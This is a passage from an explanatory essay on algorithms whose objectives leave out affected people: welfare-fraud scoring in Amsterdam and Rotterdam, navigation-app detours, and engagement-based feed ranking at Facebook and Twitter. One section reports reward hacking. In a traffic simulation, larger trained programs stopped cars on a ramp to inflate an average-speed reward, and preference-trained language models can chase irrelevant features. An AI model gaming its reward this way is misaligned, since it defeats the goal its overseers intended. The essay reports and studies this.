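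The city also found bias only in the groups it had chosen to measure, which did not include parents. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and that reweighting had widened this gap.

### Do caseworkers catch a bad score?

Both cities could point out that a person made the final decision. Whether such people notice a faulty score is hard to study, because few agencies record their staff's discussions. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) obtained transcripts from Douglas County, Colorado, of caseworker teams deciding which of 207 reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Some teams, chosen at random, could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. These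 teams opened the score only after an initial discussion of the case.

When a score matched the caseworkers' own judgment, they moved on, and the researchers saw no one question it. Caseworkers found mid-range scores uninformative, and one called them "useless". When a high or low score contradicted their judgment, they usually explained it away, for example by supposing that it gave too much weight to old reports or a parent's drinking, or that it left out something they knew about the family. Only two decisions changed because of a high score.

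Some of these explanations were correct, since the score did ignore the current report and so could not reflect a new injury. Others were based on misunderstandings, such as the belief that the score used parents' court records. Because the teams came up with a separate reason for each family, they could have missed a pattern across families, as the hospital doctors did with Impact Pro. An analyst could learn from the teams' objections by collecting them and comparing them with later outcomes, which a caseworker can't do in a meeting.

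The study covers one county soon after it adopted the tool, and the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them. Staff elsewhere have taken scores more seriously. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and fewer reports of maltreatment followed. The researchers found no sign that the score widened racial gaps. This is good evidence that staff can use a score well, but the researchers could tell that it helped only because they had a comparison group, which supervisors don't have.

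Investigators in Rotterdam would mostly have seen people whom the model, a tip or a themed study had already picked out, so they would have been in an even weaker position than the Colorado teams. They might have noticed many wasted visits but would have learned nothing about the people nobody visited.

Complaints are unlikely to fill the gap. In a 2024 letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink reported 301 complaints about how welfare staff had treated people in 2021–23. Only four complaints since 2020 had "discrimination" in their recorded subject, and the city does not sort such complaints further. An applicant wrongly picked for investigation would also seldom know how the city had treated others.

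### The bias of the old method

When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to relying on caseworkers, whose mistakes, by the city's measurements, fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the reporters that going back was also a decision, and that many of de Zwart's objections apply equally to people. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why anyone should hold a model to a higher standard than staff whose bias nobody had tried to correct. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the existing system discriminated, which she said the council had always maintained, but she did not see that as a reason to add an algorithm.

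The pilot did not prove that Smart Check was less fair than the caseworkers. Smart Check failed because the city had promised a fairer and more effective system and could not show that it had one. It is reasonable to require such evidence before introducing a new model, but the old method then stays in place without a similar test.

Groot Wassink acknowledged in his letter that the city cannot prevent bias in human decisions, because everyone has biases. He described a planned pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to find out how much bias affects whom the city investigates. Amsterdam also promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

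## Navigation apps and the streets they send traffic through

Residents of a street that navigation apps use as a shortcut can at least see and hear the cars, unlike the people Rotterdam investigated for welfare fraud, who could not tell whether a model had picked them. The residents are still affected non-users, because companies such as Google, which owns Google Maps and Waze, measure how drivers' journeys go but not how the traffic affects the people living beside it.

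### How an app chooses a route

An app stores the road network as short segments that meet at junctions. It estimates how long a car would take to drive each segment, partly from how fast users' phones are moving along it. A *shortest-path search* then works outwards from the driver's position, always extending whichever partial route has taken the least time so far, until it reaches the destination. In the simplest version, the app recommends the route R with the smallest total

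T(R) = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ,

where each t is the expected time on one segment when the car gets there. As new speeds come in, the app recalculates and may change the route.

Each company adjusts its routing formula in its own way. According to LAist's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017), the formulas can include distance and a preference for main roads over small streets, and Waze was known for prioritizing short trips over main roads.

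The total leaves out noise, exhaust fumes and the delay that one driver causes others. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) lists other omissions, such as road repairs, danger outside schools, and traffic jams that hinder access to hospitals. The paper also notes that an app gets enough data from phones only when very many people use it, and by then its advice is changing local traffic.

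Live traffic updates limit how many cars an app sends down a shortcut. As the shortcut fills up, cars on it slow down and the app stops recommending it, but only once it is no faster than the main road, and by then the street may be jammed.

### Pigou's two roads

Drivers themselves can lose time when each takes the fastest route. The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), which research on road charges such as *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing* (2026) still cites. Two roads connect two towns. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The time on the narrow road rises in proportion to the share of drivers using it, so it takes 30 minutes if half of them use it and 60 if they all do.

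As long as anyone is on the wide road, the narrow road is faster. An app that gives each driver the faster road therefore ends up sending everyone down the narrow one, and everyone takes 60 minutes. If x is the share of drivers on the narrow road, the average time is

A(x) = (1 − x) × 60 + x × 60x = 60(1 − x + x²) minutes.

The average travel time is 60 minutes when x = 1 and lowest when x = ½. With an even split, half the drivers take 60 minutes and half take 30, for an average of 45, and nobody is slower than before.

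Suppose 1,000 drivers are all on the narrow road and one of them moves to the wide road. That driver still takes 60 minutes, but each of the other 999 saves 3.6 seconds, which adds up to almost an hour. The app has no reason to suggest the move, because the whole saving goes to other people.

A company dashboard might show the percentage of users who got the fastest available route. With everyone on the narrow road, it would show 100%, since the wide road would have been no quicker. With the even split, it would show 50%, because drivers on the wide road took 60 minutes when they could have taken about 30 on the narrow one. An engineer who trusted this dashboard would put everyone back on the narrow road, although the even split is better.

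Google has tested how much of this gain is available in real cities. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in ten large American cities, in which Google Maps alternated between days of normal routing and days of modified routing. On the modified days, it steered trips away from about 100 congested segments in each city when an alternative had a similar travel time and similar types of road. Fewer than 2% of trips changed. Speeds on the congested segments rose by about 2%, and fuel consumption there fell by between 0.5% and 1%. Across all the affected roads, including those that received extra cars, speeds rose by about 0.35%. The paper acknowledges that the leading navigation products do not yet optimise routes for the whole network.

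These gains are small, perhaps deliberately. Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026) quotes an SFGATE interview with Alexandre Bayen, a co-author of the study, who warned that a larger improvement would tempt more people to drive, eventually erasing the benefit. Google declined to tell SFGATE whether it had informed the cities or the drivers.

Residents might not welcome this solution to Pigou's problem. The experiment moved cars from a few crowded roads onto many others. In its account, Google reports speeds, fuel use and emissions, but not noise or crashes. Matching road types should have kept most of the diverted cars off small streets. But if a street received 50 more cars an hour and they all kept moving, that would count as a success in the published results.

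Choosing routes to save fuel instead of time still leaves a gap between what is best for each driver and what is best overall. Google Maps has introduced a default mode that minimises each driver's carbon dioxide emissions. The University of Minnesota Center for Transportation Studies' *Real-time marginal cost estimation for eco-routing navigation guidance* points out that this is different from minimising total emissions, because drivers who follow such advice in large numbers change where congestion forms, and congested traffic emits more per mile.

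### Shortcuts through Leonia and Los Angeles

Leonia, New Jersey, is a mile west of the George Washington Bridge into New York. By January 2018, navigation apps were sending thousands of cars a day through the borough, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018). The police chief, Tom Rowe, said his 18 officers could not cope without extreme measures. That month the borough closed about 60 streets to non-residents during rush hours, with a penalty of $200 or up to 15 days in jail.

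The closures calmed the traffic, according to *Roads for Residents Only* (Brazeal, 2018), but shops complained of losing customers, and parents driving children to school said they were getting stopped. The borough's attorney told News 12 New Jersey that Leonia had never enforced the ordinance. If so, the signs and the apps probably produced most of the effect, since CBS News reported that the apps were showing the streets as off-limits to outsiders.

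Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer who commuted through Leonia, sued the borough within days, and the state's transportation department later joined the case. In *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia* (Bariso, 2018), the court struck down the ordinances on 30 August because they affected a state road and the borough had not obtained the department's approval. Leonia also had to tell the app companies that its streets were open. In September it passed two replacement ordinances and prepared to submit one of them for approval.

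Kelcie Ralph, an urban planner at Rutgers University, had suggested another approach, quoted in Rutgers Bloustein School's *Leonia's ban on commuter traffic along local roads* (2018). The borough could narrow some streets and make others one-way, so that driving through took too long for apps to suggest it. This would work because travel time is the only part of the app's calculation that a town controls, but it would also slow residents down.

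Residents of canyon roads beside the 405 freeway in Los Angeles complained for years that Waze sent heavy traffic through their narrow streets, hindering emergency vehicles. LAist reported in December 2017 that Councilman Paul Krekorian had asked Waze, without success, to remove some smaller streets from its routes. *Navigation Apps Lead to String of Crashes* (Segarra, 2018) reports that residents of Baxter Street, one of the steepest in the area, blamed apps for extra traffic and a rise in crashes.

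### Detours around the Gotthard queue

A similar dispute continues in the Swiss canton of Uri, where the motorway to Italy enters the Gotthard road tunnel. For safety, the tunnel admits at most 1,000 vehicles an hour in each direction, with a lorry counting as three. When queues form, navigation systems send drivers onto the road through the villages, where they block buses, deliveries and emergency vehicles, according to *Who Breathes the Detour?* (Zeiter, Riehl and Kouvelas, 2026). In February 2023, residents gave the canton a petition with more than 3,000 signatures.

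Because of the limit, detours cannot get more cars through the tunnel each hour. A driver who leaves the motorway and rejoins it near the entrance overtakes those who stayed in the queue. The app correctly shows that the detour is faster for that driver, but the total wait is about the same and the villages get the traffic.

The Swiss government closes the motorway entrances at both ends of the tunnel on busy days to prevent this. Bundesrat's *Ausweichverkehr entlang der Nord-Süd-Achsen im Alpenraum* (2024), a report on detour traffic in the Alps, assessed more than 80 further measures and recommended a trial of closing exits as well. It rejected tolls on the Gotthard and San Bernardino routes, partly because drivers would then have to pay to use any year-round road between the canton of Ticino and the rest of the country. The canton of Uri has announced a junction rebuild costing about 20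 million francs to relieve two of the villages. On 18 July 2026, with cars queuing for 20 kilometres, about 60 people held up traffic in the village of Amsteg by walking across a pedestrian crossing, according to blue News' *Residents of Uri Protest Against Detour Traffic in Amsteg* (2026).

Zeiter and colleagues estimated the pollution reaching people's homes, which routing companies do not report. They simulated six villages on a busy day and a quiet day in 2024. On the busy day, traffic added the most pollution per resident in Wassen, where the detour passes close to houses. On the quiet day, it added the most in Schattdorf, about twice as much as in Wassen. The simulation left out wind and used assumed background levels, so it is better for comparing villages than for judging danger to health. It also took the through traffic as given, so it cannot show how much of that traffic the apps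 caused.

### A missing bridge and the 2017 fires

A perfect, current map would fix routing failures caused by out-of-date information, but not those caused by a wrong objective. Even with such a map, the app would still have sent heavy traffic through Leonia, because that route really was faster.

Philip Paxson drowned on 30 September 2022 after driving off a collapsed bridge in Hickory, North Carolina. Schoenbaum (2023) reported for the Associated Press that his family had sued Google for negligence, alleging that Google Maps had directed him there. According to SAN's *Family sues Google over man's death after he followed Maps' directions*, the family says the bridge had washed away nine years earlier and is also suing the landowners over the lack of signs and barriers.

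The court filing includes emails from another Hickory resident, who had reported the missing bridge through the app's "suggest an edit" feature in September 2020. Google confirmed that November that it was reviewing the report, and the family alleges that it did nothing more. If the allegation is true, Google received an accurate warning through its own reporting feature two years before the death and did not act on it. Schoenbaum reported that a Google spokesman, José Castañeda, expressed sympathy and told the AP that the company's goal was "to provide accurate routing information in Maps". There appears to be no public record of a ruling.

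Map errors can be hard to fix even when nobody disputes them. In November 2026, Kast and Oldani reported in *Southfield homeowner says GPS apps are sending drivers across his front lawn* that the Michigan homeowner could not get the routing to stop.

The California fires of December 2017 involved both kinds of fault. When the Skirball Fire closed the 405 freeway, apps sent some drivers into neighbourhoods that were burning and under evacuation orders. Los Angeles police told people not to use the apps to get around the fire. City staff put reports of closed roads through several checks before passing them to Waze, and nobody had sent the apps the boundaries of the evacuation zone. Streets that residents had fled were empty, so they probably showed up as fast routes. KARE 11 quoted a user who had tried to report the freeway closure but could not mark it from outside the area.

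Waze told Carrier Management (2017) that it had marked about 150 road segments as closed but was struggling to keep up with the fires. Councilman Paul Koretz took the matter to the city council that Friday, according to MyNewsLA. Google now asks officials to send evacuation boundaries in advance, so that Waze can route drivers around an active zone by default. The boundaries supply missing data and also change the objective, because Waze now avoids a road inside the zone even if it is open and fast. Drivers can still choose the faster route.

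### Cars that never merged

In a real city, nobody has a full record of what a routing target leaves out, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) had one for the traffic simulation they built in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. In the simulation, cars on a ramp try to join a busy highway. A program controls some of the cars, and simulated human drivers control the rest. The program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. The researchers wanted short commutes without much acceleration, but in one version they rewarded high average speed instead.

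Programs with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway a little, while programs with larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp. As an invented example, suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all ten travel at 80 km/h and cover 10 km in 7.5 minutes. If it waits, the other nine travel at 100 km/h, which raises the average speed of the ten to 90 km/h and so increases the reward. But if it waits an hour before it can go, the average journey takes 12 minutes.

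Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards in four simulations, covering traffic, an epidemic, blood sugar and a video game. In five of the nine cases, programs earned more of the flawed reward while doing worse at the intended goal. In four of those five, including the one with merging cars, the behaviour changed suddenly at a certain network size, so tests of smaller networks would have given little warning. Another traffic reward counted speed only near the merge. The researchers compare this kind of mistake to that of a city that monitors only its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

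They then tested whether software could pick out the bad programs without being given the intended goal. Their detectors measured how far each program's actions differed from those of a small program that people had checked. For the average-speed reward, a detector ranked a random bad program above a random acceptable one 52.7%, 55.4% or 71.4% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are rough because the test had only 23 programs. Some detectors reached 88.9% on another traffic task, but every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. The commute times of the cars on the ramp would have revealed the problem without a detector.

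*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a later theoretical paper, helps explain such failures. It considers language models trained on people's preferences, with a reward of the form r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is how acceptable an answer really is, s is an irrelevant feature that the preference data happened to reward, and α is the weight on q. Training to raise r pushes the model towards answers that score well, but they may score well because of s. In one example, the share of acceptable answers falls even though the reward looked like a good predictor during training. The paper does not test ways of detecting the problem.

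### Residents as detectors

| Case | Who complained, and to whom | What changed | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonia | Police and borough officials, publicly | Street closures, which a court struck down | Objective |
| Los Angeles canyon roads | Residents, then a councilman to Waze | Nothing by December 2017 | Objective |
| Uri | Residents, to the canton | Closed motorway entrances and other traffic controls | Objective |
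| California fires | Drivers, to Waze; a councilman, to the city council | Waze marked closures, and now accepts evacuation zones | Mainly data |
| Hickory bridge | A local resident, to Google | Nothing before the death, the family alleges | Data |

Complaints about what the apps optimize for mostly went to public bodies, which then changed the roads. The apps' reporting tools are for mistakes and hazards, so they don't cover traffic sent down a quiet street that is open, correctly mapped and faster than the freeway. Krekorian went directly to Waze on residents' behalf, but without success.

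Residents are otherwise good at noticing changes in traffic, because they remember what their street was like before and, like Louisville's parents, can compare notes with neighbours. They are less able to identify the cause. WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'* (2018) reports that drivers had used Leonia as a shortcut for decades before the apps, and the Swiss government attributes Uri's detours to drivers wanting to avoid queues. Some of those drivers would have left the motorway without an app. Only the companies can count how many cars on a street were following a recommendation, and there seems to be no published count for Leonia or Uri.

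Residents also speak for only some of the people affected. Rosa told News 12 New Jersey that closing the side streets forced her into the New York traffic, and a town that keeps cars out may send them through the next town. The apps benefit many people. A 2021 Google study in Salt Lake City found that navigation reduced travel time by an average of 6.5% and carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7%, though outsiders cannot replicate it. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome and found that such services reduced emissions when traffic was light.

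Whether Leonia's traffic counts as goal misspecification depends on what the app is for. If the goal is accurate routing information, as Castañeda put it, the app met it. But Arora and Kreidieh write about using navigation to shape traffic "for the benefit of society", and by that standard a target limited to each driver's journey is too narrow. Google could measure more than this, since it already models how changes to a road network affect safety and emissions, according to Google Research's *Introducing Mobility AI*.

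## Feed ranking at Facebook and Twitter

Social media companies rank posts by a score that adds up predictions of what a user will do with each post, and they decide how much each action counts. Facebook rewrote its formula in 2018, saying it wanted to bring friends and families closer together. Within a year, some of its staff had concluded that the formula rewarded outrage, but the company made its main corrections only in 2020 and 2021.

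### How a feed orders its posts

When someone opens the app, the ranking software collects the posts it could show and estimates how likely that person is to like each one, comment on it, share it and so on. It learns these probabilities from what this user and others did with earlier posts. It then multiplies each probability p by a weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

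The post with the highest score goes to the top. The software estimates the probabilities, and people choose the weights. Users see the posts that rank highest, but not the weights or, usually, the posts that rank lower. In 2017, Facebook told the news site Mashable that an emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry", counted "a little more" than a like. According to internal documents reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a reaction counted five times as much as a like.

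In an invented example, one of a user's close friends has posted photos of a new puppy, and another has shared an article attacking the government's immigration policy. The new weights in the table are ones Facebook adopted in 2018, and the old weights are made up.

| Action | Chance for the puppy | Chance for the article | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 30% | 5% | 1 | 1 |
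| Emoji reaction | 4% | 6% | 1 | 5 |
| Long comment | 1% | 3% | 5 | 30 |

With the old weights, the puppy scores 0.30 + 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.39 and the article 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.15 = 0.26, so the puppy comes first. With the new weights, the puppy scores 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.80 and the article 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.90 = 1.25, so the article comes first, although the user's tastes and the software's predictions haven't changed.

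### "Meaningful social interactions"

Facebook announced the change on 11 January 2018. Adam Mosseri, who then ran the News Feed, Facebook's main feed, promised in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) to show more posts that start conversations between friends and relatives, and fewer from publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research finding that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and expected the change to reduce the time people spent on the site.

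Another motive was that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. This comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked in 2021. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) first reported what the documents contained about the ranking change in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*.

Facebook turned its goal into a points system called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* gives the weights for early 2018. A like earned 1 point, and an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned 5. A comment with at least five different words earned 30, as did a message or reshare that had either that many different words or a photo or video. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members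 of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. It used MSI both to rank posts and to judge whether later changes improved the ranking.

Staff put together the first version in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who responded than about the type of response, and many put little value on having their posts reshared. Facebook still made a bare reshare worth five likes. The team also used experiments in which some people had been given extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts those people would write. This method measures what makes people post, which may not be what they find meaningful.

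Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out to Metz that the document did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. An insult could therefore earn the same 30 points as a message of congratulation. The ranking was meant to encourage interaction that did people good, but its target was the amount of interaction, weighted by type and closeness.

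### What staff, publishers and parties saw

The change worked by most of Facebook's own measures. It slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. Reports of the documents disagree about time spent. Hagey and Horwitz write that it fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz cites an internal note from November 2019 recording more time spent looking at the feed.

The first bad sign came from repeated surveys that Facebook's data scientists ran in the summer of 2018, in which many users felt that their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive posts were the ones spreading. "MSI ranking isn't actually rewarding content that drives meaningful social interactions," he wrote. A BuzzFeed list of things that white people are supposedly guilty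 of saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its posts about animals and self-care had trouble finding an audience.

Peretti had a reason to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped by 13% in the first half of the year, but he was also well placed to see the problem. A publisher can see how hundreds of its posts perform before and after a change, while a reader sees only one feed. In November 2018, a Facebook researcher checked and found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks. The problem extended to other popular publishers. The researcher concluded that the financial incentives Facebook's algorithms created did "not appear to be aligned with our mission".

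Political parties also noticed the effects of the 2018 change. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that parties in several European countries blamed it for making politics nastier. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they were trapped in negative campaigning, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had even changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook. If so, the change also affected voters who had never opened an account. The parties' claims are weak evidence of how large the effect was, because a party that campaigns negatively has reason to blame an algorithm.

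Outsiders could see some of this. Nieman Lab (2019) described an analysis of Facebook posts that found more articles on abortion, religion and guns, and many pages where "angry" was the dominant reaction. It added that such posts might have increased even without the new formula. Public counts could not show whether the formula was responsible, because everyone's feed had changed at about the same time. Facebook was better placed to find out. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) lists an internal document about surveying a ranking *holdout* from 2018, a randomly chosen group that a company keeps off a system, or off a change to it, for comparison.

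### The weight of an angry reaction

The dispute over the angry reaction is the best-documented part of this history. Starting in 2017, Facebook counted each of the new emoji reactions as five likes, on the theory that choosing one took more effort and showed stronger feeling. A staff member soon warned that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam and abuse. The signal was also ambiguous. Zuckerberg once told a user to click "angry" to show dislike for a post, although this would make Facebook show more posts like it.

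In 2018, Facebook cut the weight of each reaction in its feed ranking to four times that of a like. The next year, its data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Staff proposed lowering the weight of "angry" and some other reactions, but the company dropped the plan at the last minute. It rejected a similar proposal later that year. In 2020, research found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. Facebook reduced the weight of every reaction to one and a half likes, and in September it set "angry" to zero.

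According to the company's data scientists, users then saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence. Their activity on Facebook did not change.

Reason (2021) objected that press coverage had left out the "love" reaction, which carried the same weight as "angry" and which people used about 25 times as often. In a typical week, users clicked "like" 63 billion times, "love" 11 billion times and "angry" 429 million times. If a "like" counted for one point and the other two for five, "angry" would have supplied about 2 billion of the 120 billion points from these three buttons, or less than 2%. So Facebook's formula did not favour anger over affection in general. But angry reactions were concentrated on particular posts, so their weight could still lift false or abusive posts above others. The improvement after Facebook removed the weight suggests that it did.

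Removing the angry reaction's weight left most of the formula in place. If all the reactions to the immigration article in the earlier example are angry, setting their weight to zero lowers the article's score from 1.25 to 0.95. The article still scores higher than the puppy post because most of its points come from comments.

### Why the evidence did not bring quick change

Facebook could act quickly on some kinds of evidence. In April 2018, three months after the launch, it found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day. By the end of September, it had identified 11 countries where it mixed MSI with more video.

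| Problem | First warning | Demonstration | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer daily Android users in India | April 2018, company data | April 2018 | By September 2018, more video |
| Angry reactions raised a post's rank | 2017 or soon after, a staff member | 2019, data scientists | September 2020, weight set to zero |
| Formula rewarded divisive posts | Autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive | November 2018, an internal analysis | In part: spring 2020 for civic and health posts, and wider tests by August 2021 |

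The loss of users in India showed up in a figure the company was already trying to raise, whereas evidence of divisiveness came from surveys, emails and interviews. The proposed remedies for divisiveness also risked lowering MSI. In the invented example, ranking the puppy first instead of the article lowers the expected points for the top place from 1.25 to 0.80, a loss of 36%. A team that judged the change by MSI would see only this loss, because MSI doesn't distinguish a pleasant conversation from an argument.

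Facebook's formula gave extra weight to posts that people were likely to comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. Removing this boost from civic and health posts had reduced false content, and in April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed going further. After a meeting with Zuckerberg, she told colleagues that he was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021, nearly three years after Peretti's email, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

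Staff also disagreed about whether the company should judge emotions. One employee called anger a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that protest movements against corrupt governments might depend on posts that make people angry. Those who wanted to treat all reactions alike won the argument in 2019. Before the team settled on a weight for "angry" in July 2020, it asked the communications department whether zero or half a point would be easier to defend in public.

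Facebook tried to compensate for its ranking formula by demoting harmful posts, but this did not always work. A typical post scored a few hundred, and Facebook often demoted a suspicious one by halving its score. In 2019, a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion, which was enough to keep them at the top of the feed even after halving. The separate demotion fault that Facebook's engineers traced in 2022 also weakened these measures.

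### Meta's reply

Facebook denied that it had ignored its own research. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021), Nick Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs, argued that any research produces some ideas worth adopting and others whose drawbacks outweigh their benefits, so declining to act on one isn't the same as ignoring it. He also accused the newspaper of quoting selectively from the leaked material.

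Zuckerberg made a different argument in a note reproduced in GoLocalProv's *Zuckerberg on Devastating Facebook Outage, Whistleblower Report, and More*. He said the company had introduced MSI knowing that people would spend less time on Facebook, which a business that put profit first would not have done. He called the idea that it deliberately pushed anger for profit "deeply illogical", because advertisers don't want their ads beside harmful posts. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades.

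Stone's point is sound, and the published accounts of the documents do not measure how much MSI changed anyone's politics. Zuckerberg was responding to an accusation of bad intent, but a formula can promote anger without anyone wanting it to, and the documents suggest this happened. Clegg's argument about tradeoffs is reasonable in general but applies poorly to the angry reaction, since the company found no loss of activity when it finally removed the weight. Executives could not have been sure of this in 2019, but they might have found out by testing the change on a small share of users.

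### An audit of Twitter from users' browsers

Outsiders can also test a feed without leaked documents. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested Twitter's feed this way in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; journal version 2025). At the time, Twitter's ranking formula used predictions of ten types of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes.

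The researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. It copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking had chosen for each person, while hiding the screen so that participants couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed, as a chronological feed would have shown. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, judging whether each was political, what emotions its author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. This design separates the effect of the ranking from the user's choice of whom to follow.

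The table gives the average difference between the two feeds in *standard deviations*, which measure how much ratings typically vary from one chronological feed to another. If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.24 would put the average ranked feed above about 59% of chronological ones, and a difference of 0.47 would put it above about 68%.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
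|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or own side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

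Twitter's ranking showed people angrier and more partisan tweets than a chronological feed of the accounts they followed would have. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones. The pattern was the same when the researchers had the language model GPT-4 judge the tweets' content instead.

The audit has limitations that probably bias its results in different directions. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter's users as a whole. They rated every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many. Users may also follow accounts that the ranking showed them, and people who tweet may have learned to write what it promotes. Both would let the ranking influence the chronological feed, making the two feeds more alike and causing the audit to understate the ranking's effect.

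### Re-ranking X from outside

Milli and colleagues measured how people felt immediately after reading single tweets. Testing whether a different order changes attitudes over several days means altering people's feeds, and for a long time researchers needed the company's help to do that. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did it without that help, using a browser extension that intercepted X's feed, sent the posts to a server, and displayed them in a new order. This added a delay of about three seconds when the page first opened. A later version of the paper appeared in *Science* in 2025.

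A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it showed at least four of these signs. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for about half the participants and left the other feeds unchanged. In a second, with 529 people, it added hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds. The changes began after three days of normal use and lasted a week, in the summer of 2024, during the American presidential campaign.

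Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.11 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more ended 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compare each effect to about three years of change in the American public's feelings about the opposing party. In short surveys inside the feed, participants' anger fell by about 5 points on a 100-point scale with fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 with more. Nearly three-quarters said afterwards that they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience, so probably few gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

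The evidence that feelings changed is good but not overwhelming. The 95% confidence interval, a range of effects compatible with the data, runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first result and from −4.79 to −0.17 for the second, so both nearly include zero. The effects on emotion were no longer detectable in the final survey, a day after the experiment. The participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and already had some politics in their feeds, so people who rarely see politics might react differently.

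The experiment also does not show how much hostility X's own formula adds, because the comparison group saw X's ordinary feed. Hostile posts made up about 11% of that feed. Political posts drew more engagement than others, so a ranking that maximises engagement probably shows more of them. But hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones.

X might be able to reduce hostility without losing much engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts, but their sample was too small to rule out a meaningful loss. In the experiment that removed hostile posts, people reposted 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in the comparison group. A difference of more than a third could still be due to chance in a study of this size, but a company would want to know whether it was real.

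### Is engagement what users want?

Economists distinguish between *revealed preferences*, which they infer from what people do, and *stated preferences*, which people express when asked. Ranking by engagement relies on revealed preferences. Its defenders can argue that clicks reflect what people want more accurately than survey answers do, since people may say they want serious news and then read gossip.

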